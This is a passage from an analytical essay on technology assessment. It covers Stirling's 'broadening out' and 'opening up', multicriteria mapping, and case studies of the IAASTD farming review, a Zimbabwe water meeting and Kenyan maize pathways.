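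Starting early can also divert attention to harms that may never happen. Experts who spend their time on Joy's self-copying machines have less time for the dust that workers in a nanotechnology plant are breathing now. Critics make this complaint about "speculative ethics", which treats an imagined future as a forecast and then debates how to prevent it. Guston and Sarewitz can reply that their scenarios concern particular lines of research and change as the research does. That reply is stronger for inhaled crystals, which a laboratory can do something about, than for distant visions of disaster.

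It does not settle how to divide attention between new technologies and old ones. Collingridge wanted people to keep monitoring entrenched technologies, and leaded petrol is a good reason to do so. By the 1970s it was no longer new, but Needleman could still discover ongoing harm, and Congress could still act on it.

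## What do broadening out and opening up mean?

An assessor who reaches funders before they divide up a budget still has to decide which options to study and how to report the results. If she compares airborne crystals only with other crystals, she leaves out cleaner factories, however early she starts. If she compares both but announces a single winner, the funders cannot tell which of her judgements produced it. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, calls the remedies for these two faults broadening out and opening up. Broadening out means widening what goes into an assessment, such as the problem definitions, options, kinds of knowledge, values and uncertainties. Opening up means reporting several defensible conclusions, each with the assumptions and values on which it depends. Its opposite, closing down, means reporting one supposedly best answer, which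 removes the judgements behind it from public debate.

### From one distinction to two

Stirling started with the reporting of results. People who worked on technology policy were debating whether experts or members of the public should carry out assessments. In an early book chapter, *Opening up or closing down?*, Stirling argued that both sides had neglected whether an assessment aims to open up the wider policy debate or close it down. A citizens' jury that has to agree on one verdict can close down a debate as firmly as a committee of engineers can.

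Stirling's *"Opening up" and "closing down"* (2008) develops the idea more fully by separating appraisal, which means gathering and weighing knowledge about a technology, from commitment, which means deciding to back it. Every government closes down at some point, because it has to commit to something. But when assessors close down during appraisal, the problem is that they make part of the choice before it reaches anyone voters can remove.

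Stirling also distinguished three reasons for doing an assessment, which *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012) explains at more length. The normative reason is that a fair and accessible process is valuable for its own sake. The substantive reason is to get better results by widely shared standards, such as public health. The instrumental reason is to win trust or acceptance for a result the sponsor already wants. In the 2008 article he argued that expert analysis and public participation are equally open to instrumental use. The maker of an SST could design either a cost-benefit study or meetings in every town near an airport to justify the aircraft.

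Stirling, Leach and colleagues (2007) paired broadening out with opening up in *Empowering Designs*, a paper on how assessments could serve poorer people better. Ely and colleagues applied the pair to TA in 2014. They wrote that an exercise is broader the more evenly it treats the reasonable alternatives, so a study that covers the SST at length but barely mentions trains is still narrow. In their account, opening up concerns how assessors communicate their findings to the client and to everyone else in the political debate.

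Their interest in alternatives comes from a view of how technology develops. In *Towards innovation democracy?*, Stirling (2014) described innovation as a series of branching choices, where money and effort spent in one direction usually leave less for the others. He rejected the picture of a race along one track, in which a country can only go faster or slower. Regulators tend to miss these choices because they consider products one at a time. They ask whether a new pesticide is safe enough to sell, but nobody has the job of asking whether farmers would do better with a different way of controlling pests.

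### Broad or narrow, open or closed

Because one idea concerns inputs and the other outputs, an assessment can have either quality without the other. Four possible studies of the SST show the combinations:

- A narrow and closed study considers one aircraft design, puts a price on every effect, and reports that the programme would yield a net benefit of so many million dollars.
- A narrow and open study uses the same design and the same method, but repeats the calculation with several prices for a quiet night. It reports that the SST pays if people value quiet below a certain sum and loses money if they value it more.
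- A broad and closed study brings together residents, pilots, chemists and railway engineers, compares aircraft with trains, and requires everyone to sign a single recommendation.
- A broad and open study brings in the same people and options, and reports which of them favour which option and what they would have to believe to change their minds.

A broad but closed study is the easiest kind to mistake for a democratic one. Stirling warned in 2012 that when the organisers of public engagement insist on consensus, the exercise can shut out real participation as much as any narrow risk assessment. The residents in the third study may have talked for days about lost sleep, but a minister who reads only the agreed recommendation will not learn that they objected.

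Breadth and openness are less independent in practice than in principle. Breadth limits openness because assessors can open up only what they have examined. The narrow and open study can show how its conclusion depends on the price put on quiet, but it contains no findings about trains. Assessors can, however, study a great deal and then leave most of it out of the summary, so openness does not limit breadth in the same way.

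A narrow and closed study isn't always bad, either. OTA gave a single finding on whether polygraph tests worked for screening employees, and few people would have gained from a range of conclusions. Stirling and his colleagues object to closing down when the evidence allows several reasonable answers but the report presents only one.

### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

To judge how many reasonable answers remain, an assessor has to know what kind of knowledge is missing. Stirling calls incomplete knowledge "incertitude" and divides it by whether people are confident that they know what could happen, and whether they are confident that they know how likely each possibility is.

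When the answer to both is yes, he calls the condition risk. An airline that has flown similar engines for decades knows how they fail and how often. Analysts can multiply the size of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and compare designs. Conventional risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis work well here, although somebody still has to decide which designs to compare and how much safety is enough.

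Uncertainty, in Stirling's strict sense, means that people know the possible outcomes but have no firm basis for assigning them probabilities. For example, chemists might suspect that exhaust from several hundred SSTs could thin the ozone layer, but no such fleet has flown and their models give different results. Ely and colleagues recommend methods that don't depend on a single probability. In sensitivity analysis, the assessor changes one assumption at a time and sees whether the conclusion changes. In interval analysis, she carries the lowest and highest plausible values through the calculation. She can also use rules of thumb, such as preferring the option whose worst outcome is least bad, or looking for steps that would be worth taking whatever happened.

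Ambiguity is disagreement about how to define outcomes, compare them or decide which ones count. It can persist after the event. Everyone in a town may agree that a sonic boom passed over at six in the morning and broke no windows, and still disagree about whether it did any harm. Stirling pointed out that in the dispute over GM crops, some people used "harm" to mean damage to human health, while others meant damage to wildlife, local food cultures, small farmers' livelihoods or public control over seeds. Measuring any one of these more accurately would not show how much it matters compared with the rest. Ely and colleagues suggest addressing ambiguity with scenarios, deliberation among people with different views, and methods that map those views side by side.

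The last condition, ignorance, covers effects that nobody has thought of. When manufacturers introduced CFCs, nobody had considered that they might damage the ozone layer, let alone tried to estimate the probability. No method can reliably reveal such effects. Assessors can, however, examine properties of a technology that would help people cope with a surprise, such as how easily they could reverse or adapt it and whether they would have alternatives. This is close to Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to correct. Stirling added that societies produce some of their own ignorance. Once people have committed money and careers to one approach, fewer of them investigate the others, and the resulting lack of evidence then looks like a reason not to pursue those alternatives.

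Brooks's 1976 ideal, a forecast of the full range of consequences with at least their probabilities, fits only the first of these conditions, because it needs a complete list of outcomes and a likelihood for each. Under uncertainty the likelihoods are unknown, under ambiguity people disagree about what belongs on the list, and under ignorance the list is incomplete in ways that nobody can see. Ely and colleagues conclude that such a forecast cannot handle the deeper unknowns that come with innovation. Their criticism of the ideal is right, but it is less damaging to Brooks himself, who called it an ideal and later included CFCs among his examples.

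The four conditions can overlap. Stirling presented them as descriptions of how confident people feel in their knowledge, not as objective facts about a technology. An engine maker may therefore treat ozone damage as a risk with a known probability while a chemist treats it as an uncertainty. The scheme doesn't determine which of them is right, but the chemist can use it to explain what she is objecting to.

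### Is there always a probability?

Many statisticians would reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. On the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, and people revise it as evidence arrives. An expert can then always give a probability, even for an event that has never happened, by stating what odds she would accept in a bet on it.

Stirling accepted that experts can name such figures, but he objected that different experts can reasonably name different ones and that no calculation turns them into a single objective value. Suppose one atmospheric chemist puts the chance of serious ozone damage at 2 percent and another puts it at 30 percent. The average is 16 percent, which neither of them believes. If a government would cancel the SST at anything above 1 percent, the disagreement doesn't matter, and the assessors can say so in their report.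 If it would cancel at 10 percent, the decision depends on which chemist is right, and readers who see only the average can't tell that.

Willy Aspinall, a risk consultant and professor at Bristol University, defended a position in between. He had worked on volcanic eruptions and earthquakes, where officials want a plain answer. According to Resources' *The Cooke Method* (2010), he agreed that forcing experts into a consensus can be counterproductive, but thought advisers should use a formal procedure to elicit experts' judgements, put numbers on their uncertainty, and build those numbers into the decision.

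Aspinall's approach works best where people agree on what they are predicting and will find out fairly soon whether it happened. Forecasts of volcanic eruptions, for example, can be checked, and experts who are often wrong can lose influence. The approach can therefore reduce what Stirling calls uncertainty. It can do little about ambiguity, because an expert's record in predicting eruptions does not qualify her to decide how many disturbed nights an hour's faster travel is worth.

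Stirling supported his argument about ambiguity with Nobel-winning work in rational choice theory, which he took to show that no general form of analysis can guarantee a uniquely best answer. He seems to have meant the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining individuals' rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem is a serious obstacle to anyone who claims to have calculated what society prefers, but it does not show that all options are equally good or that analysis can't eliminate some of them.

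### How multicriteria mapping works

Multicriteria mapping (MCM) is Stirling's method for studying options under uncertainty and ambiguity together. A researcher interviews participants one at a time or in small groups and gives them a core set of options, to which they can add others. The participants then choose their own criteria for judging the options, so one may choose cost and safety while another chooses noise and local jobs.

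A participant scores every option twice on each criterion, once assuming things go badly and once assuming they go well. The researcher records the reasons, which help to tell whether a wide gap between the two scores means that the participant is unsure or that performance depends on circumstances. The participant then weights each criterion by how much it matters. Software combines the scores and draws a horizontal bar for each option, running from its pessimistic to its optimistic total.

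The method combines the scores in a weighted sum. It multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds the results, once for the pessimistic scores and once for the optimistic ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a government wants to improve travel between two distant cities. It can support a supersonic airliner (A), fast trains (B) or wider motorways (C). Two participants choose the same criteria, speed and quiet, and agree on every score from 0 to 100. They differ only in their weights. A business traveller gives speed 0.7 and quiet 0.3, while a resident under the flight path gives speed 0.3 and quiet 0.7. For the traveller, the airliner's pessimistic total is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20, which is 55, and its optimistic total is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40, which is 75. The other totals follow in the same way:

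| Option | Speed score | Quiet score | Traveller's total | Resident's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: supersonic airliner | 70–90 | 20–40 | 55–75 | 35–55 |
| B: fast trains | 30–50 | 70–90 | 42–62 | 58–78 |
| C: wider motorways | 20–30 | 20–40 | 20–33 | 20–37 |

The motorways score lower than the trains on both people's weights. The same is true for anyone who uses these scores and cares at all about quiet, because even at their best, the motorways are noisier than the trains at their worst and no faster. An assessor can therefore advise against the motorways without knowing what the government values. She could not be quite as firm if the airliner were the only alternative, because on the resident's weights the motorways' best total is 37 and the airliner's worst is 35.

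The choice between the airliner and the trains depends on values. If both perform at their worst, or both at their best, the airliner scores higher when speed carries more than about 56 percent of the weight, and the trains score higher when it carries less. Uncertainty also matters, but more for the traveller than for the resident. The resident prefers the trains even if they disappoint and the airliner succeeds, because the trains would still score 58 to the airliner's 55. The traveller's bars overlap, so she might regret choosing the airliner if it performed badly and the trains performed well. Better evidence about performance would therefore be useful to her, but it would not change his preference unless it moved the scores outside the ranges they had agreed.

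An analyst under pressure to give one answer could average the weights to 0.5 each. The trains would then score 50–70 and the airliner 45–65. Recommending trains on the basis of that five-point lead would be closing down. Neither participant holds those weights, and readers couldn't tell that the recommendation reverses for someone who cares a little more about speed.

Brooks's 1969 panel had objected to subtracting one person's pains from another's pleasures. MCM partly avoids this problem, because each participant adds up only their own weighted scores and the researcher compares the resulting rankings. But a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on any other. A resident who thinks that no saving of time could justify waking children every night cannot express that with a weight, so the researcher would have to report the objection separately. Participants also cannot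 score an effect that nobody has imagined, though someone worried about ignorance could add a criterion such as reversibility.

### How this differs from a list of options

OTA's reports also gave Congress several options and no recommendation, but Stirling and his colleagues added the conditions that favour each option. On travel between the two cities, OTA's analysts might have dropped the motorways and listed the airliner and the trains, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. That list would amount to "A or B", while the mapped version amounts to "A if you give speed most of the weight, B if you do not". Ely and colleagues call this plural and conditional advice. It is plural because it contains more than one reasonable conclusion, and conditional because it ties each conclusion to what a person would have to accept to reach it.

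A senator who reads the first version has to work out for herself which option suits her priorities. The second version shows this to both her and her constituents. If she votes for the airliner, they can ask why she thinks speed matters more than their sleep, and she cannot reply that the experts recommended it. Ely and colleagues regard such differences in values as matters for politics and democratic accountability, not technical analysis.

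The mapped version also shows why an option was left out. OTA's analysts might simply have dropped the motorways, but an opened-up report would state that they fail under both sets of weights and which scores make them fail. A road builder who believed that new surfaces would make motorways much quieter could then challenge the noise score.

The contrast is one of degree. Some of OTA's advice in 1985 was also conditional, but OTA explained what should follow from a decision without saying which values would justify it. OTA could have opened up many of its lists by adding a paragraph on who would prefer each option and why.

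An assessment can consult many people without explaining why they disagree. The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development, a large intergovernmental review that finished in 2008, involved hundreds of people and offered options instead of a single recommendation. But Ely and colleagues found that it had not explored the worldviews behind its participants' bitter dispute over GM crops, so readers could see that the experts disagreed but got no systematic explanation of why.

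### Would anyone be able to decide?

Some members of Congress had wanted clearer advice from OTA and would probably have complained about conditional advice as well. A minister who has to act within days may not want advice with two conclusions. *Pandemics, policy, and pluralism*, a paper on the response to COVID-19, lists a similar "pragmatic" objection, that more pluralism is likely to inhibit evidence-based policy in practice.

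Ely and colleagues reply that a government can still decide in much the same way as before, but with a clearer view of what the choice depends on. *Risky Advice*, a commentary by Stirling and a colleague, suggested that decisions might even become more efficient if experts documented their reasons for disagreeing and stopped looking for one definitive judgement. *New Models of Technology Assessment for Development*, a 2011 report by Ely, Van Zwanenberg and Stirling, made the related point that assessors may have less work once they no longer have to produce a single answer.

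They also point out that a government can sometimes back more than one option. If the airliner and the trains each suit a large group, supporting both accommodates people who will never agree and provides some insurance against surprises. This works for research programmes and power stations, where a government can fund some of each option. It doesn't work for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to flood a valley or whether to allow supersonic flight over land.

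These replies show that decisions remain possible, but not that they would be made as quickly. Ely and colleagues offer no measurements of speed, and they concede that researchers still need to find out how accessible MCM's results are to policymakers. Delay favours whoever benefits from the existing arrangements. In 1979, for example, the makers of leaded petrol needed only a postponement. Plural advice is least likely to cause paralysis when a report eliminates some options and states the remaining choice in a sentence, as one can with the airliner and the trains. The risk is greater with nine options and dozens of criteria.

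### Does every view count?

Opening up can leave several legitimate conclusions, but Ely and colleagues deny that it means "anything goes". They expect an opened-up assessment to find many options, such as the motorways, that do badly from every point of view. They argue that rejecting such an option is more robust than an ordinary rejection, because it holds under several sets of assumptions instead of one.

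The reply holds only for the points of view that the assessor has included. Suppose a third participant lives in a small town between the two cities and adds the criterion of access for places like hers. She scores the motorways 80–90 on access, the trains 20–40 and the airliner 0–10, and she gives access a weight of 0.6 and the other two criteria 0.2 each. The motorways then total 56–68, the trains 32–52 and the airliner 18–32. The motorways, which the other two participants had eliminated, now win easily, although nobody has changed a score.

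This is a good argument for broadening out before ruling anything out. It also reveals a gap in the theory. Ely and colleagues repeatedly refer to "reasonable" assumptions and alternatives but offer no test of what is reasonable. Without one, an assessor can't tell when she has heard enough perspectives, or whether to exclude a participant who gives all the weight to the beauty of contrails.

Brooks's appeal to evidence can fill part of the gap. Scores are partly claims about the world, and a participant who insists that an SST makes no noise is mistaken. Weights are not factual claims, so assessors who keep them separate from scores can test the scores against evidence while accepting different weights. Some scores, however, such as one for "fairness", will combine factual and value judgements.

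### Would it help people who manufacture doubt?

Companies have sometimes protected a harmful product by exaggerating disagreement among scientists. A lobbyist with that aim could welcome a method that treats different interpretations equally and emphasises what is unknown. He could commission a favourable study, ask for it to appear beside the others, and tell legislators that the science was unsettled.

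According to Food Governance's *Keep it complex* (2015), Stirling argued in a 2010 article that a single definitive statement of the science is more vulnerable to manipulation than plural and conditional advice, because anyone who controls that statement controls all of the advice. He conceded that plural and conditional advice can also be manipulated, but thought it would make political pressure easier to see.

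The history of lead gives Stirling some support. For decades, much of the official reassurance about lead relied on one expert's mistaken threshold for safe exposure, and a report that set out rival interpretations might have weakened that reassurance earlier. In his 2014 paper, Stirling also warned against treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, a mistake that is easier to make when a report contains a single reassuring number.

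But the history also shows the weakness of the reply. By the time Needleman had measured lead in thousands of children's teeth, giving the industry's interpretation equal space would have misled readers, even if the report had openly named the sponsor of that interpretation. Disclosure helps only if readers notice it, and a busy legislator may see that experts disagree without reading who paid them. The idea of ignorance is especially easy to abuse, because nobody can prove that a chemical, or a ban on it, has no unknown effects.

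An assessor can reduce the danger by requiring evidence for each factual claim, reporting how strong the evidence is, and saying when a dispute is about values. These precautions are compatible with what Stirling and his colleagues propose. But taking them means closing down some factual questions, and the proposals would be more convincing if Stirling and his colleagues explained when an assessor should do that.

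### Who picks the perspectives?

Opening up may shift influence from the expert who used to name the best option to the organiser, who recruits the participants, writes the invitation, chooses the core options and edits the report. An organiser who wanted the airliner to look popular could interview ten frequent flyers and one resident, or leave trains off the list and hope that nobody added them.

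Critics have found this problem in real exercises. Levidow (2022) examined participatory assessments of agricultural biotechnology and concluded that the way organisers designed and managed them imposed boundaries between the supposed need for biotechnology and alternatives to it, between scientific and policy questions, and between the roles of experts and lay people. These boundaries closed issues down, although some participants opened them up by challenging the boundaries. Chilvers (2008) studied British specialists who run such exercises. The principles that emerged included a warning against a "technocracy of participation", in which experts in running participation acquire the authority that technical experts once had.

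Stirling and his colleagues largely accept the point. Ely and colleagues acknowledge that people who frame an assessment can settle its answer in advance, deliberately or not, and they list selecting participants among the difficulties they have not overcome. MCM offers partial protection, because participants can add options, choose their own criteria and have their reasons recorded. An outsider can then see that ten of the eleven people interviewed were frequent flyers. Organisers already had this power at OTA, where the governing board and staff decided which questions to study and whom to put on each panel, and the reports did not show what a different panel would have concluded.

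None of this protects people who weren't invited to take part. If a panel chose the participants, someone would still have to choose the panel. Elections or random selection of citizens could end this regress, but mapping provides neither. Mapping also doesn't measure how many people hold each view, so a view held by one person in a thousand can take up as much of the page as one held by most of the country. This helps ensure that a minority is heard, but a minister who wants to know how many people would accept the airliner will have to find out another way.

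## What happened when assessments were broadened and opened in practice?

In 2014 Ely and colleagues supported their proposals with three exercises that dealt with poorer countries: a global review of farming, a three-day meeting on water in Zimbabwe, and a study of maize farming in Kenya. In each case the organisers started from a problem instead of a technology, as in Brooks's "problem assessment". They had to decide whom to invite and what to do when participants disagreed.

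Governments and donors had often introduced technologies in poorer countries without asking the people who would use them. Ely and colleagues' 2011 report mentions solar cookers, which largely failed in Africa in the 1970s because local women feared burning their hands and preferred not to cook outside at noon. In western Kenya, people were reluctant to use white bed nets against malaria, apparently because the nets looked like burial shrouds. More people used them once the colour changed. Even thorough engineering tests could have missed these problems.

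### A global assessment of farming

The World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) announced the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) in 2002, and it ran from 2003 to 2008. Its purpose was to find out how farming knowledge and technology could reduce hunger and poverty without damaging the environment. Robert Watson, a chemist who had chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), directed it.

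According to *The mobilization of international expertise for global governance in IAASTD* (Labbouz and Treyer, 2010), the organisers combined two earlier models. A panel of governments made the main decisions and approved the summaries line by line, as in the IPCC. A board brought different interests together, as in the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a global study that Watson had also led. Half of the IAASTD board's 60 members represented governments. The other half came from international institutions (eight), companies (six), farm producers' groups (six), campaigning and development charities (six) and consumer groups (four). Greenpeace and the seed and pesticide company Syngenta both had seats.

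The organisers consulted more than 800 people about the scope. About 400 authors then wrote one global and five regional reports, which went through two rounds of outside review. In all, about 900 people in 110 countries took part. Ely and colleagues put the cost at about $15 million. Labbouz and Treyer give about $12 million for the meetings and the secretariat, so the larger figure may include other expenses.

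The assessment was broad in its sources, options and authorship. The steering committee decided that authors should consider farmers' and consumers' knowledge as well as published science, and the options covered farm subsidies in rich countries, trade rules and patent law. Each chapter needed equal numbers of male and female authors, and its two lead authors had to include a woman and someone from a developing country. Some participants welcomed the range of subjects, but one commentator complained that "if you propose everything, then you don't prioritise anything".

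The rules did not ensure that authors knew much about ordinary farming. Scoones (2009), in *The politics of global assessments*, drew on about 30 interviews with participants and asked whether living behind razor wire in a smart suburb of Harare or Nairobi gave an expert any special insight. Some authors did have experience of farming, including a Zimbabwean economist who told him that she came from a farming area and had lived the life of a dryland farmer.

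The people Scoones interviewed agreed that working farmers and their organisations had hardly any part in the consultations or the writing. Ely and colleagues go slightly too far in reporting that neither had direct representation, because Scoones lists the International Federation of Agricultural Producers and an organic farming federation among the board's members. The organisers encouraged authors to consult more widely but could not always pay for it. La Via Campesina, an international peasant movement, stayed away from such official processes because it feared being co-opted.

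Few farmers took part, so charities and campaign groups spoke for them. Romeo Quijano, who represented the Pesticide Action Network on the board, acknowledged that most progressive farmer and peasant organisations were absent, and urged his colleagues to reach out to them. Scoones noticed that the campaigners had largely decided in advance which views counted as progressive. Some industry and government participants replied that genetically modified (GM) crops worried charities in rich countries more than farmers in poor ones. These participants were also speaking for farmers, and neither side could easily prove the other wrong without more farmers there.

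Participants quarrelled early on over computer models. Researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute in Washington proposed to calculate the results of four scenarios for the world up to 2050. They argued that well-tested models would give the assessment an objective basis. Some campaigners and other participants thought the models relied on outdated economics and dealt poorly with the distribution of gains and with ecosystems. An African author complained that "the process imposed them".

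The organisers eventually replaced the scenario chapters with a simpler set of projections. Scoones points out that the most powerful participants did not get their way, which suggests that the discussion was real. But the assessors missed an opportunity to open up the assessment. The critics had said that better quantitative models existed, so they might have run two or more models and shown readers which conclusions depended on which assumptions.

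### The dispute over GM crops

Many campaigners entered the assessment fearing that it would make GM crops appear to have public approval. The expectation on an industry-funded website was that the crops would be assessed scientifically, which Scoones took to mean that the assessment might prove them useful.

By late 2007 the companies were unhappy with the drafts. Deborah Keith, a Syngenta scientist, wrote in *New Scientist* that the authors had disregarded the benefits of existing technologies, made claims the evidence did not support, and examined organic farming less critically than biotechnology. CropLife International, the industry's federation, complained that its members could not get their perspectives into the drafts. The heads of a network of 15 public agricultural research centres also thought the authors had played down biotechnology's actual and potential benefits.

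The other side argued that many of the claimed benefits depended on crops that did not yet exist, and that evidence from the field was limited. They raised questions about biosafety, patents and corporate control, and wanted governments to be cautious. Jack Heinemann, a biosafety researcher, wrote that nobody should dismiss the report just because they disliked its answers. Another group of critics suspected that the companies had left to discredit the assessment.

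Syngenta's representative left the board and Monsanto stopped funding the work. Fifty-seven governments approved the result at a meeting in Johannesburg in April 2008. The United States, Canada and Australia did not fully approve it and recorded objections about biotechnology and trade.

The final text avoided a verdict on GM crops. The synthesis report stated that information about them could be "anecdotal and contradictory", and recommended research that started from local priorities. Labbouz and Treyer quote a crop scientist who thought that the assessment's many interpretations had "devolved into 'I'm okay; you're okay'". His complaint has some force, because the assessors could have judged the evidence on health and left politicians to decide whether farmers should depend on a company for seed.

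Ely and colleagues blame the quarrel on some participants' refusal to accept that the report accurately described divided opinion. That explanation is too generous to the report, which, as they admit, did not explore the worldviews behind the division. Keith similarly complained that the draft did not maintain and highlight the differences between participants' perceptions and the scientific facts. She and the report's academic sympathisers disagreed about GM crops, but both wanted a clearer account of the disagreement.

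Such an account might have described GM crops as attractive to someone who expects the promised varieties to arrive and gives most weight to yields, but less attractive to someone who relies on field results so far and cares most about farmers' control of their seed. The companies might still have left, since it would not have endorsed their products, but governments would have learned more about what the choice depended on.

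The assessment's sponsors had hoped for a common vision of the future, but it is hard to produce one while also reporting several defensible visions. Labbouz and Treyer conclude that IAASTD failed as an attempt at consensus but can be considered a success as advocacy for a different kind of agriculture. Although the reports officially offered only options, Watson told journalists that "business as usual is not an option", and campaigners announced that small farms and ecological methods were the way forward.

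Ely and colleagues praise the assessment's authors for not letting the biotechnology industry use it to promote its products. But if Labbouz and Treyer are right, other participants used it to promote their own vision by reducing thousands of judgements to one message. That would be awkward for supporters of opening up, because it would mean that a report presenting many views can still be closed down by the way people quote it.

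The assessment's practical effect is uncertain. No government had to act on it, and Ely and colleagues could not establish that it changed spending on agricultural research. Experts discussed it at an FAO forum in 2009 and at an international research conference in 2010. A British government review in 2011 also kept its idea that farming has several functions besides producing food. Feldman and Biggs (2012), in *The Politics of International Assessments*, traced its place in later debates on food security, poverty and equity. People kept reading and arguing about the assessment, but none of this shows that it made farmers better off.

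### Clean water in Zimbabwe

The second exercise was a three-day meeting on a single problem, held in Harare in 2006. The development charity Practical Action, the think tank Demos and Lancaster University ran it as part of a series on nanotechnology that the British government supported. They asked whether nanotechnology could help to halve the number of people without clean water by 2015, one of the UN's development goals. Scientists from Zimbabwe, South Africa and Britain took part, as did officials from several ministries and residents of two communities, one urban and one rural.

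The organisers gave a whole day to what was wrong with the water supply, rather than spending all three days on nanofilters, which use extremely fine structures to clean water. Participants then compared the filters with wells, hand and foot pumps, boiling, chemical treatment, improved sanitation and several other options, including water divining. After two days they agreed that "there is no real water quality issue that cannot be solved with existing technologies".

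The residents explained why people still lacked clean water even though the technology existed. Earlier equipment had broken down, and they could not get the parts or skilled help to repair it, so they had come to depend on charities. A nanofilter that worked in a laboratory could fail in a village for the same reasons. The residents thought access was the main obstacle to using new water technologies, while the scientists put more emphasis on involving communities in developing them. Participants also asked who would own and control any new equipment.

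Ely and colleagues present the conclusion about existing technologies as an example of opening up, but it fits broadening out better. The participants reached it because they had considered many options, and they reported it as a single agreed finding. The report's list of unresolved questions was more open, and included when nanotechnology might work well combined with older methods. A potential investor in nanofilters could use that list to see what they would have to show.

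The finding was also sweeping for a three-day meeting, and the published accounts give no sign that participants tested it against measurements of polluted water. Its more modest value was to give officials a reason to compare nanofilters with repairs to existing pumps before spending money on either.

Practical Action's staff concluded that including officials had led to better understanding than a less participatory exercise would have. But Ely, van Zwanenberg and Stirling concede in *Experiments in Technology Assessment for International Development* that the meeting may not have directly changed policy, partly because circumstances in Zimbabwe ruled out investment.

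Practical Action held related events in Peru and Nepal. In Peru, a seminar in 2007 and a workshop in 2008 dealt mainly with mercury pollution from small mines in the Andes. The two events led to a regional network and a Spanish-language website, and informed a later project to design and test an arsenic sensor.

At a workshop in Kathmandu in 2009, participants wrote a design brief for a device to detect arsenic in water. They learned that villagers preferred a display with numbers to one with colours, and that marking wells could cause cultural difficulties. They also discussed how accurate the device needed to be, what temperatures it had to withstand and who would maintain it. The exercise was close to constructive TA, because users' preferences became design requirements. The brief is also the clearest practical benefit from any of the water exercises, although it concerned how to build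 a device more than whether to build one.

### Nine ways to farm in a drier climate

The Kenyan study came closest to what Stirling and his colleagues recommend. In 2008 researchers with British public funding asked how farmers in Kenya's semi-arid areas, where maize is the key crop, could respond to climate change. They talked to farmers, plant breeders, officials, farm advisers and seed company executives, and identified nine "innovation pathways". Some involved better maize from companies, public laboratories or farmers themselves, and others replaced maize with other crops. The pathways also differed in how much farmers would have to buy.

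The researchers used multicriteria mapping, in which participants give each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on criteria they choose themselves. They interviewed men and women separately, and richer and poorer farmers separately, so that the more powerful members of a community would not speak for everyone. Participants chose 147 criteria in total, including cost, pests, drought, food security and whether farmers had the necessary knowledge.

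The researchers were surprised that maize farmers, the biotechnology industry and public-sector scientists were all more optimistic about switching to other dryland crops than about most ways of improving maize. The industry might have been expected to prefer new maize seed, which it could sell. A study that compared only varieties of maize would not have found this agreement.

In IAASTD, the pressure for a common vision helped to produce an evasive text. The researchers in Kenya recorded each group's view separately, without asking the groups to agree, and then found that the views overlapped. A minister could have used this overlap to justify funding trials of dryland crops while the argument over GM maize continued.

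The mapping also showed a difference between farmers and the usual suppliers of seed. When farmers in the Sakai area compared the pathways on economic and market criteria, both the richer and the poorer groups scored locally improved seed above the dominant approach, new maize seed from companies or public laboratories. The two groups differed in other respects, so a single average for "farmers" would have hidden part of the result.

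These scores are still opinions, from which a minister can learn what people expect from dryland crops, but not how much the crops would yield or whether anyone would buy them. Someone must also sort 147 criteria into groups before an official can read the results, and a different sorting might reveal different patterns. Ely and colleagues argue that the method should help decision-makers understand their choices, but they don't report that any official used the Kenyan results to make a decision.

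In 2011 Ely and colleagues also listed a multicriteria mapping exercise on the edges of Indian cities. They thought the method could work at any scale, from a village to a group of participants in several countries. That would make it much easier to repeat than an assessment with 400 authors, if researchers had the training and the software.

### How strong is this evidence?

Ely and colleagues chose three cases that already had the qualities they recommend. The choice is understandable, because they wanted a range of subjects, scales and costs, and few assessments of any kind had taken place in poorer countries. But cases chosen this way can show only that broad and open assessment is possible. To learn whether it works better, researchers would also have to study conventional assessments of similar problems, and open ones that went badly for reasons other than a walkout.

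The evaluators were not independent of the cases either. Stirling developed multicriteria mapping, and all three authors' research centre published the Kenyan study. They based their judgement that the Zimbabwe meeting improved understanding on an interview with a member of the charity that helped run it. IAASTD has had more outside scrutiny, although Scoones commented on an early draft of Ely and colleagues' report. Labbouz and Treyer took more account of hostile reactions, but they relied partly on Scoones's analysis and did not assess whether IAASTD's reports were correct.

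The lack of a comparison is a more serious problem, because nobody knows what Kenyan officials, or the designers of the arsenic sensor, would have done without these exercises. Ely and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that governments rarely admit that an assessment changed their minds. They also thought it too early to look for effects on the technologies themselves. These are good reasons why an effect might not be found, but they would apply equally if the exercises had changed nothing.

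The case for broadening out is stronger than the case for opening up. Participants in Zimbabwe and Nepal raised practical problems that engineers might well have missed, and in Kenya the researchers found agreement on an option that did not involve maize. These findings can be valuable whether or not a ministry acted on them. But an ordinary survey of users might have produced some of them, and only a direct comparison would show how much the longer discussions added.

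None of the three cases shows that officials or citizens made better use of several conditional conclusions than of one recommendation, which is the evidence needed to support opening up. A citizens' jury in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh suggests that a definite verdict can attract more attention. Farmers on the jury rejected much of the state government's plan for agriculture, including its promotion of GM crops, which prompted questions in the British parliament because Britain was supporting the plan. Ely and colleagues suggest that reporting several views might have led to a more constructive debate. That is plausible, but reporting several views might also have prompted fewer questions in parliament.

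The cases also do not establish whether broader assessment is worth the money. They cost between $15,000 and $15 million, and some other exercises in the 2011 report cost less than $20,000. Ely and colleagues doubted that anyone could reliably calculate the social return on an assessment, though an arsenic sensor that villagers can read is a good return on a small workshop. The small exercises also depended on foreign money and organisers. When the funding ended, no local office was responsible for continuing the work or reminding officials of the findings.

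Researchers could get better evidence, even without a perfect experiment, by giving one group of officials a single recommendation and another a set of conditional conclusions from the same study, then comparing what each group understood and decided. Ely and colleagues themselves called for baseline studies and long-term funding to find out how well the new approaches work. They also proposed that governments commit in advance to answering an assessment in detail and publishing their reasons. Officials could still reject its findings, but outsiders could see which ones they had considered and why they had rejected any.

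## Does taking part in an assessment give the public any influence?

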